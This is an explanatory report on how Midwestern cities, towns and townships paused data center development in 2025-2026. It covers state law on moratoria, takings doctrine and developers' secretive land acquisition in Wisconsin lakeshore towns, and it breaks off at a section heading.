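# Data center pauses in Minnesota, Illinois, Wisconsin and Ohio in early 2026

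## What the four disputes were about

In early 2026, local governments in the American Midwest tried to halt or slow the construction of data centers while they worked out how to regulate them. Eagan in Minnesota, Aurora in Illinois, a group of lakeshore towns in Wisconsin and several townships in Ohio used different methods, with varying success. All four disputes concerned very large buildings full of computers, which were hard to fit into zoning rules written for warehouses, offices and factories.

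### Data centers and the Midwest

A data center is a building that houses computers which store and process data for users elsewhere. When someone opens a file in cloud storage or asks a chatbot a question, computers in a data center process the request. In *Data Centers in 2026*, a talk to a Wisconsin audience, Haensch (2026) divides data centers into three kinds. An enterprise data center serves the organization that owns it. The owner of a colocation data center rents space in it to several customers. A hyperscale data center is a very large building or campus, usually for a single technology company.

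Hyperscale projects caused most of the conflict. In *Moratorium Nation*, a working paper on local building pauses, Bommarito (2026) describes them as campuses that draw 100 megawatts or more on sites of several hundred acres. A hyperscale building may cover 250,000 square feet and use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as a typical commercial building.

A megawatt (MW) is one million watts. It measures how much electricity a building draws at a given moment, not how much it uses over a month. One of Nvidia's recent AI chips, by Haensch's figures, draws between 700 and 1,200 watts, which puts it somewhere between a refrigerator and a window air conditioner. One megawatt is therefore enough for roughly 800 to 1,400 such chips, before any allowance for cooling them. Microsoft's campus at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would need 2,000 MW, and the developer Vantage's campus at Port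 Washington 902 MW. Together with three smaller projects in the state they come to more than 4,500 MW, which Haensch notes the grid did not yet have. (One of the five, at Menomonie, had already stalled by March 2026.)

The need for electricity on that scale largely explains where developers look for land. Haensch points out that they favor places near existing high-voltage transmission lines. Cooling also matters, because computers turn the electricity they use into heat. Operators usually remove that heat with drinking-quality water, although closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water, need less. A cool climate and plentiful fresh water make cooling easier, and Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026) lists both among Michigan's attractions, along with a recent sales tax exemption. Wisconsin and Ohio also offer sales tax exemptions.

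The newest projects also need far more land than the data centers of the 2000s and 2010s, which were mostly built in and around cities. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that two-thirds of new facilities are now planned for rural communities. In the Midwest, that often means farmland overseen by small local governments that have never handled a project this large.

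### What a moratorium stops

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. It is meant to keep things as they are while officials study the matter and write rules. According to Bommarito, the halt must be temporary, accompany an active planning process and address concerns the government has identified. An open-ended halt without a study is a ban or an indefinite delay, even if it is called a moratorium.

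During a pause, the planning office stops accepting certain applications. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications that would allow anyone to build, expand or operate a data center (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Most pauses last 6 to 18 months, and the most common first term is 12 months, based on local government meeting records (Adhikari, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*).

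A pause usually doesn't affect data centers that are already running, and it often exempts projects that already have permits. Denver's one-year moratorium exempted the city's roughly 50 existing centers and construction that already had permits, including a contested new building by the company CoreSite, News From The States reported. Tulsa, Oklahoma, let major projects already in development go ahead, according to Kiowa County Press' *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows*.

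Bommarito examined the texts of 348 moratoria on data centers and other infrastructure and found no exemptions in 77% of them. Without an exemption, a developer halfway through the approval process has to rely on state law or a court. During a pause on permits, developers can still buy land, including farms, or sign a land option, a contract that secures the right to buy later at a set price.

A pause can also end in regulation or a permanent ban. Adhikari describes how Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse after passing data center regulations, while voters in Monterey Park, California, replaced theirs with a permanent ban in June 2026. Most local governments say they want something closer to the first outcome. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most local moratoria were pauses for writing development standards, not outright bans.

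### Cities, Wisconsin towns and Ohio townships

Eagan and Aurora are cities, each with an elected council that writes the zoning code for all land inside the city limits and a professional staff that applies it.

A Wisconsin town is a unit of rural government, with an elected board that governs land outside any city or village. It may cover many square miles of farms with no town center, and it often shares control over land use with the county. An Ohio township is similar, with three elected trustees governing an area outside the cities and villages. Ohio's constitution grants home rule, a general power to act on local matters, to cities and villages but not to townships, which get their authority from state statutes.

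Some Ohio townships have hardly any zoning. In Hamilton Township, in the rural south of the state, few or no zoning requirements apply to data centers, whereas a developer in Preble County needs a series of planning commission approvals, according to WYSU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers*. Towns and townships can also lose control of zoning to a neighboring city or village if it annexes the land a developer wants.

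### The four efforts, September 2025 to March 2026

- September 2025: Aurora, a large city west of Chicago, began a 180-day pause. In the same month Jerome Township, near Columbus, Ohio, adopted a nine-month moratorium.
- January 2026: The village of Lordstown, in northeastern Ohio, passed an ordinance of its own. Around 18 Ohio communities were considering pauses or had enacted them, by WYSU's count.
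- Early 2026: In Wisconsin's lakeshore towns, residents and local officials resisted developers' offers for farmland before any formal application had arrived.
- February 17, 2026: Eagan's city council voted unanimously for a one-year pause on large data centers close to homes, to end on February 17, 2027. Colvin, in *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments*, reported that it might be the first such vote by a Minnesota city.
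- March 2026: Aurora's pause came to an end, and permanent rules took its place.

### How far the movement spread

Bommarito identified at least 222 infrastructure moratoria in 30 states as of April 2026. About 207 of the 222 entries mention data centers, but the count also includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage, and some measures that local governments had proposed but not yet passed. Ohio had the most entries of any state, with 35. Illinois had five, Minnesota had four, and Wisconsin was not among the 21 states with three or more.

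Of the entries with a recorded date, 59 fell in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. The true numbers are probably higher. Bommarito's notes on the dataset, *Known gaps and limitations*, call it a lower bound, because a small rural township that passes a 90-day pause without posting its minutes online or getting press coverage will very likely be missing from it.

The most usable later figure for data centers alone comes from Adhikari, who works for GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings. Between January and early September 2026, the firm found 270 jurisdictions that had adopted a data center moratorium and 25 that had extended one, for a total of 295. GatherGov's headline number, 632, is more than twice as large because it includes places that had only introduced an ordinance or told their staff to study one. The firm used an AI model to sort the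 meeting records into these stages, so the boundaries between them are approximate. The wider count includes 36 jurisdictions in Wisconsin, the fourth-highest total of any state, although the state had hardly appeared in Bommarito's inventory a few months earlier.

Other counts from the same months vary widely, mainly because their compilers counted different things. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities' tracker listed 76 local governments in August that had attempted a moratorium or ban, at least 10 of them in Illinois. Tilton, using data from the mapping organization FracTracker Alliance, found nearly 700 local measures that month, 84% of them enacted, but that total includes zoning updates and other protective ordinances. In October, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the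 country have paused data centers* (2026) put the number of places with a moratorium or ban at almost 500. A reasonable single estimate for adopted pauses is about 300 by September 2026, though this is probably low.

Opposition also took forms other than moratoria. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, when Eagan voted and Aurora finished its rules. By the day after the November midterm elections, voters across the country had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers that year and had favored tighter controls in 46, according to the Ballotpedia figures that Greenwood cites.

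### The complaints and the case for building

Residents' complaints were much the same from state to state. Many objected to noise. By Bommarito's figures, cooling equipment and backup generators at a hyperscale site produce a continuous 75 to 85 decibels outdoors. Residents also worried that a very large new customer could strain the grid and raise everyone else's bills. The utility AEP Ohio refused new connection requests from very large users between 2023 and 2025. At the Eagan council meeting, a resident, Leo Caravello, told Colvin and the council that Minnesota's water supply is abundant but not infinite. In rural areas the loss of farmland matters at least as much, and it has put conservative farming communities on the same side as city residents whose main concern is the climate. Secrecy makes these effects harder to judge. In Gizmodo's *Denver announces data center moratorium as opposition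 picks up steam*, the energy researcher Eric Masanet said that very few operators disclose their energy and water use, and that nondisclosure agreements hide the needs of projects under construction from the public.

The case for building data centers rests on tax revenue, construction work and the demand for computing. WYSU reported two estimates of the industry's tax contribution in Ohio. An audit commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, credited data centers with $931 million in state and local taxes in 2023. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation put the figure at more than $1 billion for 2024, though only $260 million came directly from the industry. Haensch cites industry figures showing that Virginia, the largest American market, had 14,240 data center construction jobs in 2024, and that each permanent job inside a center supported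 another 3.5 elsewhere. Data centers could use 6.7% to 12% of all US electricity by 2028, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*, and existing centers cannot meet the forecast need for AI. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told WYSU that the industry follows noise regulations and is committed to covering the cost of its energy, and that many centers use closed-loop water systems.

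The economic claims deserve some caution because the benefits depend heavily on when they arrive and who receives them. Virginia's data centers provide an average of only about 20 permanent jobs each. Many are smaller than the ones planned for Wisconsin, but Bommarito estimates that even a hyperscale facility may employ no more than 50 to 150 people once it is running. Property tax revenue can also be slow to benefit the public. A Wisconsin municipality may borrow against a project's future property taxes to pay for building work, and the new tax revenue must repay that debt first. Haensch warns that it can take 20 years for the full gain to reach the public, by which time the computers, which last three to five years, will have needed replacing several times. The state exempts that equipment from sales tax, so it also forgoes revenue with each replacement.

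## Where a local government gets the power to pause data centers

A local government in the United States has only the powers its state allows, so whether a pause is legal depends first on state law. Minnesota and Wisconsin have statutes on temporary pauses. Illinois and Ohio have none, and local governments there rely on more general powers, which are broad for a city such as Aurora and narrow for an Ohio township.

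### From the state's police power to a local ordinance

A local government's power to pause data centers comes from the state's police power, which is its inherent power to make laws that protect public health, safety and welfare. States rarely use this power to regulate individual plots of land. Instead, they delegate part of it to local governments, either through an enabling statute, which lists what a local government may do, or through home rule. The local government then adopts an ordinance under the delegated power. According to Bommarito, if any of these steps is missing or defective, the moratorium is void, however good the reasons for it.

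Under Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the state grants expressly or by necessary implication, and courts resolve doubts against the local government. Home rule, the opposite approach, lets a local government act unless the state prohibits the action. Many states mix the two, as Ohio does with its cities and townships.

The stricter rule can make a pause impossible. Virginia's supreme court voided Fairfax County's freeze on site plans in 1975 because the state's zoning statutes gave the county no power to impose one. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, has since concluded that it could not lawfully pause applications. It instead made data centers a conditional use, which requires case-by-case approval. Pennsylvania's supreme court reached a similar result in 2001. The judges reasoned that a power to enact zoning does not necessarily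 include a power to suspend it, according to *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, an analysis from Columbia Law School's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law.

A local government with the power to act must still check whether state or federal law pre-empts, or overrides, its rule. Few states have pre-empted local control of data centers specifically. West Virginia did in 2025, with a law that blocks any local ordinance limiting large data center projects. Laws on other subjects can also pre-empt local rules, as in the claim that utility regulation overrides Eagan's ordinance.

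A council can enact a pause as an interim zoning ordinance, which temporarily changes what the zoning code allows and must follow the procedure for zoning changes. It can also use a police power ordinance, which regulates an activity and usually requires fewer steps. If a council chooses a police power ordinance to save time, a court may decide that the measure really regulates land use and strike it down for skipping the zoning procedure. In some states, a council cannot suspend an ordinance by resolution.

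These procedural points matter because courts seldom question the policy itself. The US Supreme Court approved zoning in 1926, in a case from the village of Euclid, Ohio, and held that a zoning decision stands if its merits are fairly debatable. Bommarito finds that courts most often invalidate moratoriums for procedural defects.

### Minnesota: a statute written for pauses

Minnesota has the clearest law of the four states. Section 462.355, subdivision 4, of its statutes authorizes interim ordinances, the legal form a moratorium takes in the state. Eagan used this power in February 2026.

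Under the 2025 Minnesota Statutes, a city can adopt a pause only if it is conducting a study, has authorized one, or has held or scheduled a hearing. The study or hearing must concern the city's comprehensive plan, which guides its long-term development, or its "official controls", which include zoning, subdivision rules and building codes. Newly annexed land that has no plan or controls also qualifies. This subdivision of the statute does not require a delay between authorizing a study and adopting the pause, so a council could do both on the same evening.

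The interim ordinance may then restrict or prohibit any use or development in all or part of the city for up to one year from its effective date. The subdivision requires a public hearing before adoption only if the pause affects livestock production or housing, so a city can pause data centers before a developer who hears of the plan has time to file.

Developers who have already filed keep some protection. An interim ordinance may not halt or delay a subdivision of land that already has preliminary approval. It also may not extend the city's deadline under section 15.99 for deciding an application filed before the ordinance took effect. This limit requires the city to decide the application on time, but not to approve it. The deadline is normally 60 days, and a request counts as approved if the city misses it. Bommarito writes that an interim ordinance suspends the deadline, but the statute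 rules this out for applications already on file.

Extensions are hard to get. The council must hold a public hearing at least 15 but no more than 30 days before the pause expires, publish notice at least ten days before the hearing, and adopt written findings. For Eagan, whose pause ends on February 17, 2027, the hearing would have to fall between January 18 and February 2. The council also needs one of these grounds:

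- A federal, state or metropolitan agency has not finished a review that the law requires. The pause may then continue for up to 120 days after the city receives the result.
- Another process required by state statute, federal law or a court order is incomplete. The limit is again 120 days after it ends.
- The city had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the pause. It may then add up to a year.

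For the first two grounds, the review or process must still be incomplete 30 days before the pause expires. An unfinished study or a late draft of the new zoning rules is not a ground for an extension. Bommarito's summary, that extensions can bring the total to about 30 months, therefore overstates what the law allows a city that already has a plan and runs out of time. Counties have more freedom to extend a pause under a separate statute, Minnesota Legislature's *Interim Zoning*, which allows a one-year emergency measure and a renewal of up to a year without a similar list of grounds.

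In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a moratorium is valid only if the local government adopts it in good faith and for a limited period, and proceeds promptly with its study.

### Illinois: what home rule gives Aurora

Illinois has no statute that authorizes a moratorium or limits its length, but its general zoning statute delegates broad power to municipalities. Its constitution also gives home rule to every municipality with more than 25,000 residents unless the voters reject it. Aurora is far above that threshold.

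A home rule city may exercise any power that pertains to its own government and affairs, including regulation for public health, safety and welfare, unless the state has limited that power. Aurora therefore did not need a law that mentioned moratoria to begin its 180-day pause. It also had more freedom than a city in Minnesota or Wisconsin to choose the pause's length and procedure.

That freedom also leaves the city less sure that a pause is valid, because no statute sets out steps to follow. Where moratorium power is implied, Bommarito explains, courts judge reasonableness case by case. They consider whether the pause has a legitimate public purpose, a reasonable length and a scope that fits the problem, and whether the government is planning in good faith. A six-month pause that leads to permanent rules should do well on all of these, but one that a council renews repeatedly without producing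 any rules would be much harder to defend.

### Wisconsin: a narrow statute and divided control

Wisconsin's statute, section 66.1002, lets cities, villages and towns enact a "development moratorium". The Wisconsin Legislature's *2011 Wisconsin Act 144*, which created the section, defines the term as a moratorium on rezoning land or on approving its division into lots, which is much narrower than the halt to building the term suggests.

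The statute covers a data center only if the project needs one of those approvals. A developer who wants to build on farmland usually needs a rezoning, so a pause can stop that project early, but it cannot stop a data center on a single parcel that already has suitable industrial zoning. The Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020), slides from a town law conference, lists building permits, driveway permits and zoning changes other than rezonings among the matters that the statute does not address.

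Under the version of the law that the Wisconsin Legislature published in July 2026, a municipality can enact a moratorium only if it has a comprehensive plan, is preparing one, or is preparing a significant amendment to one in response to changed conditions. Until the end of 2027, some municipalities that are exempt from the planning requirement also qualify. The governing body also needs a written expert opinion that a moratorium is justified. If it believes that development would overburden public facilities, the opinion must come from a registered engineer. If it relies on a significant threat to public health or safety, the opinion may come from an engineer, a physician or a registered nurse.

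The municipality must then hold a public hearing, with at least 30 days' notice. The ordinance must describe the problem, the action the municipality will take, the area affected, and the length of the pause with reasons for it. It must also exempt any rezoning or land division that would have little or no effect on the problem. The pause can last up to 12 months and be extended once, by up to six months. Madison adopted a one-year pause on data center approvals under this statute in January 2026.

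The moratorium applies only to requests submitted on or after its effective date, so a developer who reads the notice has a month to file before it takes effect. Moratoria are supposed to prevent this sort of rush, which the Towns Association calls the "race of diligence".

The plan requirement may also exclude some rural governments. The Wisconsin Department of Administration's *2023 Wisconsin Comprehensive Plan and Local Land Regulations Inventory Report* counted 479 local governments, a quarter of the total, that regulated zoning or land division without a current comprehensive plan. Some of them may still qualify, since section 66.1002 requires a municipality to have enacted a plan but sets no limit on the plan's age.

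A Wisconsin town can adopt a zoning ordinance once its voters have given the town board the powers of a village, but if the county has its own zoning ordinance, the county board generally has to approve the town's. Other towns come under county zoning, and the county decides requests to rezone land there. The moratorium statute does not cover those requests, because it applies only to requests submitted to a city, village or town. A 2015 law also forbids counties to enact development moratoriums.

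Such a town may still be able to pause land divisions. The Town of West Point, which was under county zoning, stopped accepting applications to divide land while it updated its comprehensive plan. Associations of realtors and builders sued, but the Wisconsin Court of Appeals ruled in 2008 that the state's land division law authorized the moratorium. This kind of pause helps a town only when a developer needs to split a parcel, and a developer who buys whole farms may not need to.

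Another Wisconsin law allows interim zoning for up to two years, but only in a municipality that has not yet adopted a zoning ordinance. It is uncertain whether a municipality with ordinary zoning has an implied power to pause other approvals. In 1996 the Court of Appeals called such a power arguable for cities but did not decide whether it exists.

### Ohio: why townships have less power than cities

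Ohio's constitution grants home rule only to municipalities, meaning cities and villages, so townships do not have it. The Ohio Attorney General (2003) explained in Opinion 2003-024 that a township therefore has no inherent police power to zone and can use only the authority that a statute gives it.

Ohio townships get their zoning power from chapter 519 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Township Zoning*. Under section 519.02, township trustees may regulate the location, size and use of buildings and the use of land for public health and safety, in accordance with a comprehensive plan. For nonresidential buildings such as data centers, they may also regulate height and bulk for the general welfare. The section does not mention moratoria. Other parts of the chapter withhold power over farming and over the structures and land of public utilities, so a township cannot use zoning to block a utility's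 substation or power lines.

A township moratorium therefore depends on implied power, and the best support for that power is the Attorney General's opinion. In 2003 officials in Violet Township, near Columbus, wanted to halt new housing for two years while they improved roads, sewers and water supply. The Attorney General concluded that section 519.02 "may support" a temporary moratorium, depending on its terms and circumstances. Courts had already found other implied powers in the chapter, such as setting minimum lot sizes and limiting a zoning permit to six months.

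The opinion is useful, but it is advisory and does not bind courts. It also concerned housing in a township that already had zoning, and the justification was a shortage of infrastructure. Trustees who pause data centers for time to study them are making a somewhat different argument. Athens Township (2026) still cited both section 519.02 and the opinion as authority for its pause.

The Attorney General described a 1979 decision in which an Ohio appeals court upheld a halt on building permits in Mayfield Heights, a city with inadequate sewers, provided that the city acted promptly to fix them. Bommarito's claim that no Ohio appellate court has directly ruled on the validity of moratoria is therefore too strong for cities, though the decision did not settle what a township may do.

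Trustees can reduce the uncertainty by adopting the pause as a formal zoning amendment, as Montgomery Township (2026) proposed to do with a two-year prohibition, but this takes time. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a federal ruling from 2000, Dowd held that a township has no authority to make substantive zoning changes without following section 519.12. The case concerned a rezoning in Copley Township that would have stopped a planned car dealership. Under the procedure he described, the township zoning commission holds a hearing, the county or regional planning commission makes a recommendation, and the trustees hold a second hearing. If the trustees adopt the amendment, voters have 30 days to petition for a referendum before it takes effect. Even if each body acted immediately, the minimum notice and waiting periods totaled about two months.

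A township with no zoning faces a much longer process. The trustees must declare their intention to zone, appoint a five-member commission, and hold hearings on a complete plan, with 30 days' notice of each. A majority of voters must then approve the plan, and the trustees must file the measure 90 days before the election. In one township that WOUB covered, the steps ran to at least September 18, past the August 5 deadline for the November ballot.

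Chapter 504 of the Ohio Revised Code offers larger townships a partial remedy called limited home rule. Townships with at least 5,000 residents outside any city or village are eligible, as are those with 2,500 to 5,000 that meet extra conditions, including a petition and an annual budget of at least $3.5 million. Most need a public vote to adopt it, but trustees in a township of 15,000 or more can do so unanimously, subject to a possible referendum. The township can then exercise powers of local self-government and adopt police regulations that do not conflict with general state law. It can also amend its zoning without county planning review (Ohio Revised Code, 2025).

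This gives the trustees a second legal basis for a pause, but they may enforce chapter 504 resolutions of this kind only through civil fines of up to $1,000. Fines that small would hardly deter the developer of a hyperscale campus, so a limited home rule township still has good reason to base its pause on zoning.

Ohio counties cannot always impose a pause. In Richland Source's *Richland County commissioners oppose data center plan but cannot ban them* (2026), Commissioner Tony Vero said that the county had no authority to impose a countywide moratorium. Yet WOSU (2026) reported that Butler County's commissioners approved a six-month pause for six townships in June 2026. This is probably because Ohio counties can administer zoning in townships that have accepted it, but have no general power over other townships.

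### The federal limit: when a pause becomes a taking

A pause that state law allows must also comply with the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A regulation can amount to a taking if it restricts the use of land severely enough, even if the owner keeps the land. The local government would then owe the owner money for the period of the restriction.

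The leading case on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Two moratoria had stopped virtually all development on land near Lake Tahoe for a total of 32 months while the agency wrote a regional plan. The landowners relied on an earlier rule that a regulation is automatically a taking if it removes all economic value from land. The Supreme Court voted 6–3 not to apply that rule to a temporary pause. The majority reasoned that ownership extends over time as well as area, so a temporary ban cannot make land worthless because the value returns when the ban ends.

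Courts must instead use the balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the rule's economic impact on the owner, how much it upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Owners rarely win under this test. A pause that covers only data centers should be easier to defend than the Tahoe moratoria, since the owner can usually still farm the land or build something else on it.

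The Supreme Court never applied the *Penn Central* balancing test to the moratoria in *Tahoe-Sierra* because, as the Ohio Attorney General noted, the landowners had not appealed their earlier loss under that test. The decision is therefore not a general approval of 32-month pauses, although Bommarito describes the majority as having upheld that length. The majority warned that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism. Harvey County, Kansas, may test that warning with the data center pause it adopted in January 2026, which runs almost three years, to the end of 2028.

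Columbia Law School recommends several ways to lower the risk, each of which bears on the *Penn Central* factors. A short pause limits the owner's losses. Applying the pause only going forward, and exempting applications already on file, protects developers who spent money relying on the old rules. A hardship process lets the local government grant relief, before a lawsuit, to an owner who can show that the pause has removed all beneficial use of the property.

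The pause should also treat similar projects alike. If a county approves one data center and then halts applications as soon as a second developer files, that developer may have an equal protection claim, particularly if the record shows that opposition to its project prompted the halt.

### What the ordinances leave out

Many local governments omit these protections. Bommarito found that 77.3% of moratorium texts had no exemptions and 58.9% did not define the use they restricted. Only about one in five contained the detailed findings that courts expect, though 64.3% stated an intention to study the subject. The sample includes pauses on solar, wind and battery projects, so the rates for data center pauses alone may differ.

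An ordinance that doesn't define "data center" could apply to a server room in a hospital or office, or a developer could argue that a large computing campus falls outside it. The effect of a missing exemption varies by state. Minnesota's statute protects approved subdivisions and existing deadlines whatever the local ordinance contains. In Wisconsin, an ordinance must exempt low-impact projects to comply with the statute. Illinois and Ohio have no moratorium statute that sets minimum protections, so exemptions there depend more on the wording of the ordinance.

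### The four states compared

| State | Source of power | Time limit | Required procedure | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (cities) | Section 462.355, subdivision 4 | One year; extensions only on listed grounds | A study underway or authorized, or a hearing held or scheduled | An unfinished study does not justify an extension |
| Illinois (home rule cities) | Constitutional home rule and general zoning statute | None in statute; must be reasonable | No special moratorium procedure in state law | Courts judge reasonableness case by case |
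| Wisconsin (cities, villages and towns) | Section 66.1002 | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 6 | Comprehensive plan (or exemption), expert report, resolution, and hearing with 30 days' notice | Covers only rezonings and land divisions; leaves a gap under county zoning |
| Ohio (townships) | Implied from section 519.02; limited home rule under chapter 504 for some | None in statute; must be temporary | For a zoning amendment: two hearings, usually county or regional review, and a 30-day wait | No statute mentions moratoria, and the implied power is largely untested in court |

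## Acting before an application arrives: Wisconsin's lakeshore towns

A moratorium stops applications, but a data center developer does much of its work before applying. It looks for land near power lines, approaches the owners and may negotiate privately with local officials. In Wisconsin's lakeshore towns, residents and officials confronted a developer, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, at this early stage. The Houston company buys and prepares land for large data centers that other companies will run. Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, says Cloverleaf brokered the land and utility deals for Microsoft's campus at Mount Pleasant and Vantage's at Port Washington.

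### How a developer assembles a site

The first sign of a project may be a call to a landowner from a local real estate agent, who may be working for a company whose name doesn't reveal the real buyer. In Greenleaf, a village in Brown County, the offers came from Bear Creek DevCo LLC, a Delaware company, and the agent could not tell owners what the company planned to build. WPR's *Mysterious land offers in rural Brown County raise concerns* matched Bear Creek's principal address to Cloverleaf's.

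An owner willing to sell can sign a sale contract or a land option. The developer typically pays a fee for an option, and the owner then cannot sell to anyone else until it expires. The developer can walk away and lose only the fee. Options suit projects that need many adjoining parcels and a rezoning, because the developer can secure the land first and buy it only if the rezoning is approved. Some Greenleaf owners had reportedly agreed to sell, but it is unclear whether they signed options or sale contracts.

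Early agreements also put pressure on the remaining owners. Kyle Swalheim, who has a farmhouse and about 36 acres in Greenleaf, told the Green Bay radio station WTAQ (2026) about the agent's call. The agent said that other people had already signed and suggested that Swalheim would not want to live near what was coming.

Confidentiality agreements can keep owners from comparing notes. Ryan Nowak, who sold land for the Port Washington data center, recalled signing documents that barred him from discussing offers with his neighbors. Local governments sign such agreements too. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026) found them in four of the state's seven major pending projects. In Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000, the public learned of a $1 billion project in stages:

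- December 2023: The city's development corporation signed a nondisclosure agreement with a shell company, Balloonist LLC. It could not reveal even that the project existed.
- July 2024: The city council voted 12–0 for an agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. Neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data center.
- November 2024: The council created a special tax district to help fund the development, again with no mention of a data center in the agenda or minutes.
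- February 2025: The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" but did not name the company.
- December 2025: Meta, the owner of Facebook, confirmed its involvement.

Tricia Braun, who leads the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, defended early secrecy, saying companies do not want competitors to know where they plan to invest. She would tell the public once staff have checked the zoning, water and power and the proposal is ready for elected officials. Prescott Balch, a retired technology executive who advises residents near proposed sites, wants disclosure as soon as local leaders start to consider a project. In January 2026, State Representative Clint Moses introduced a bill to ban nondisclosure agreements for data center proposals in Wisconsin.

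Developers may also settle which government will control a site before they have a customer for it. In Port Washington, Cloverleaf first obtained an agreement that allowed the city to annex land in the neighboring town. WPR reported that the deal let Cloverleaf pitch the site to operators such as Google or Meta, which wanted assurance that annexation could happen soon. A town board that waits for a rezoning request may therefore find that residents have already signed away their land and a neighboring city is ready to take over the zoning.

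### Carlton and Greenleaf turn Cloverleaf away

Carlton is a farming town on Lake Michigan in Kewaunee County, next to a closed nuclear power plant. Cloverleaf told NBC 26 that the area's proximity to the electrical grid had attracted it (*Wisconsin lakeshore towns resist data center development on farmland*). The company approached landowners and the town's chairman, David Hardtke, a third-generation farmer. Hardtke asked for a public information meeting. He said Cloverleaf refused to hold one, and he took the refusal as a sign that the project would be bad for the town.

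Cloverleaf dropped its plan for Carlton in late 2025. Its chief development officer, Aaron Bilyeu, gave a friendlier account to Dunlap (2026), in *Kewaunee County town staves off plan for a land purchase*. Bilyeu said that the chairman told the company he did not support data centers, and that they shook hands and parted.

Not all residents agreed with the chairman. Chris Kohnle, the head of a local farm supply center, feared that farmland lost to development would never come back. Dan Giannotti thought the county had stagnated since the nuclear plant closed, and hoped a large employer would bring new homes and businesses. Adam Diehl, a farmer whom Cloverleaf approached, declined to sell because a data center was not the legacy he and his wife wanted, but he saw the jobs as a benefit.

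Greenleaf is inland, and the dispute there lasted about two weeks. Around the turn of the year, agents began calling the owners of roughly two dozen properties. On January 5, 2026, about a dozen residents went to a meeting of the planning commission that Greenleaf shares with the town of Wrightstown. William Verbeten, the town's chairman and a member of the commission, had learned of the project only that day. He told WTAQ that officials needed to look into it and could not "just say no".

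A week later Cloverleaf withdrew. Bilyeu said in a statement to WTAQ (2026) that the company respected the wishes of village and town leaders who did not want data centers, and that it would keep looking in northeastern Wisconsin. Residents met that evening at a local brewery, where opposition was overwhelming. One of them, Bill Van de Voort, said he could never take the money and leave a data center behind for his neighbors.

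Bilyeu later told Dunlap that other developers were looking for sites in the area, and that Cloverleaf was the only one to identify itself and talk openly. Cloverleaf did speak to Carlton's chairman and give interviews, but in Greenleaf the first approaches came through an agent and a company with a different name, and the commission learned of them from residents.

### Comparing the offers with farmland values

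The Greenleaf offers ranged from $50,000 to $120,000 an acre. At the lower price, Swalheim's land would have brought more than $1.8 million. Both prices were far above the value of farmland. As a rough comparison, the largest sale that Wisconsin Watch identified in land records from Port Washington, farther south on the lakeshore, was 173 acres with a fair market value of $590,000, or about $3,400 an acre.

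At that value, 36 acres of farmland would be worth about $123,000. The offer of $50,000 an acre was almost 15 times as high, and the offer of $120,000 an acre was 35 times as high. These multiples are probably too large, because Wisconsin assesses farmland for tax by its value in farming, which can be well below what a buyer would pay, and because Swalheim's property includes a house. But even if similar land in Greenleaf sold for $15,000 an acre, the lowest offer would be more than three times the market price.

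Swalheim turned down the $1.8 million offer because he did not think the money could replace what he had. The difficulty is partly practical, because a seller who wants to keep farming or living in the country must buy another property nearby, perhaps at the same time as neighbors who have also just been paid well for their land.

### Sellers and neighbors in Port Washington

Port Washington shows what can happen when enough owners accept. Developers spent at least $125 million there on about 1,500 acres or more, and a 672-acre data center is under construction. Wisconsin Watch compared sale prices with fair market values:

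| Property | Fair market value | Sale price | Price as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karrels family farmland, 173 acres | $590,000 | $10.2 million | 17 |
| Bonnie Schlenvogt's home and 65 acres | $437,000 | $3.44 million | Nearly 8 |
| Ryan Nowak's 65-acre property | Less than $450,000 | $1.75 million | About 4 |
| Curtiss Smith's home and 4 acres | $258,000 | $895,000 | 3.5 |

Nowak regretted the sale. His new home is nicer, he said, but it is on 1.5 acres about ten miles away, and he has little money left. Schlenvogt sold the same amount of land, with a similar fair market value, for almost twice as much. The buildings or their position within the site may explain part of the difference. Nowak signed the secrecy papers before he hired a lawyer, so he had little chance to find out what his neighbors were getting.

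Smith, a crane operator, negotiated alone and appreciated the money, but later wondered why he had signed so early. He bought a farmhouse a mile away and still sees the data center every day. The highest-paid sellers declined to comment. Mayor Ted Neitzke, the project's most prominent supporter, said the sellers feared becoming targets for its opponents and had happened to live in the right spot.

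Neighbors outside the site face many of the same effects as the people who sold, but they received no offer and so have no payment to help them move. Amanda Mueller, one of these neighbors, worries about environmental damage and falling property values, and feels trapped beside the project.

Port Washington's voters gained more control only after these sales. In April 2026, about 66% of them backed requiring voter approval for development incentives worth $10 million or more, according to WPR's *Port Washington Passes Referendum On Data Center Deals* (2026). Miston's *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance* (2026) reported that a regional chamber of commerce group sued, but a judge upheld the ordinance in October. The ordinance applies to future projects.

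### The search moves to Mishicot

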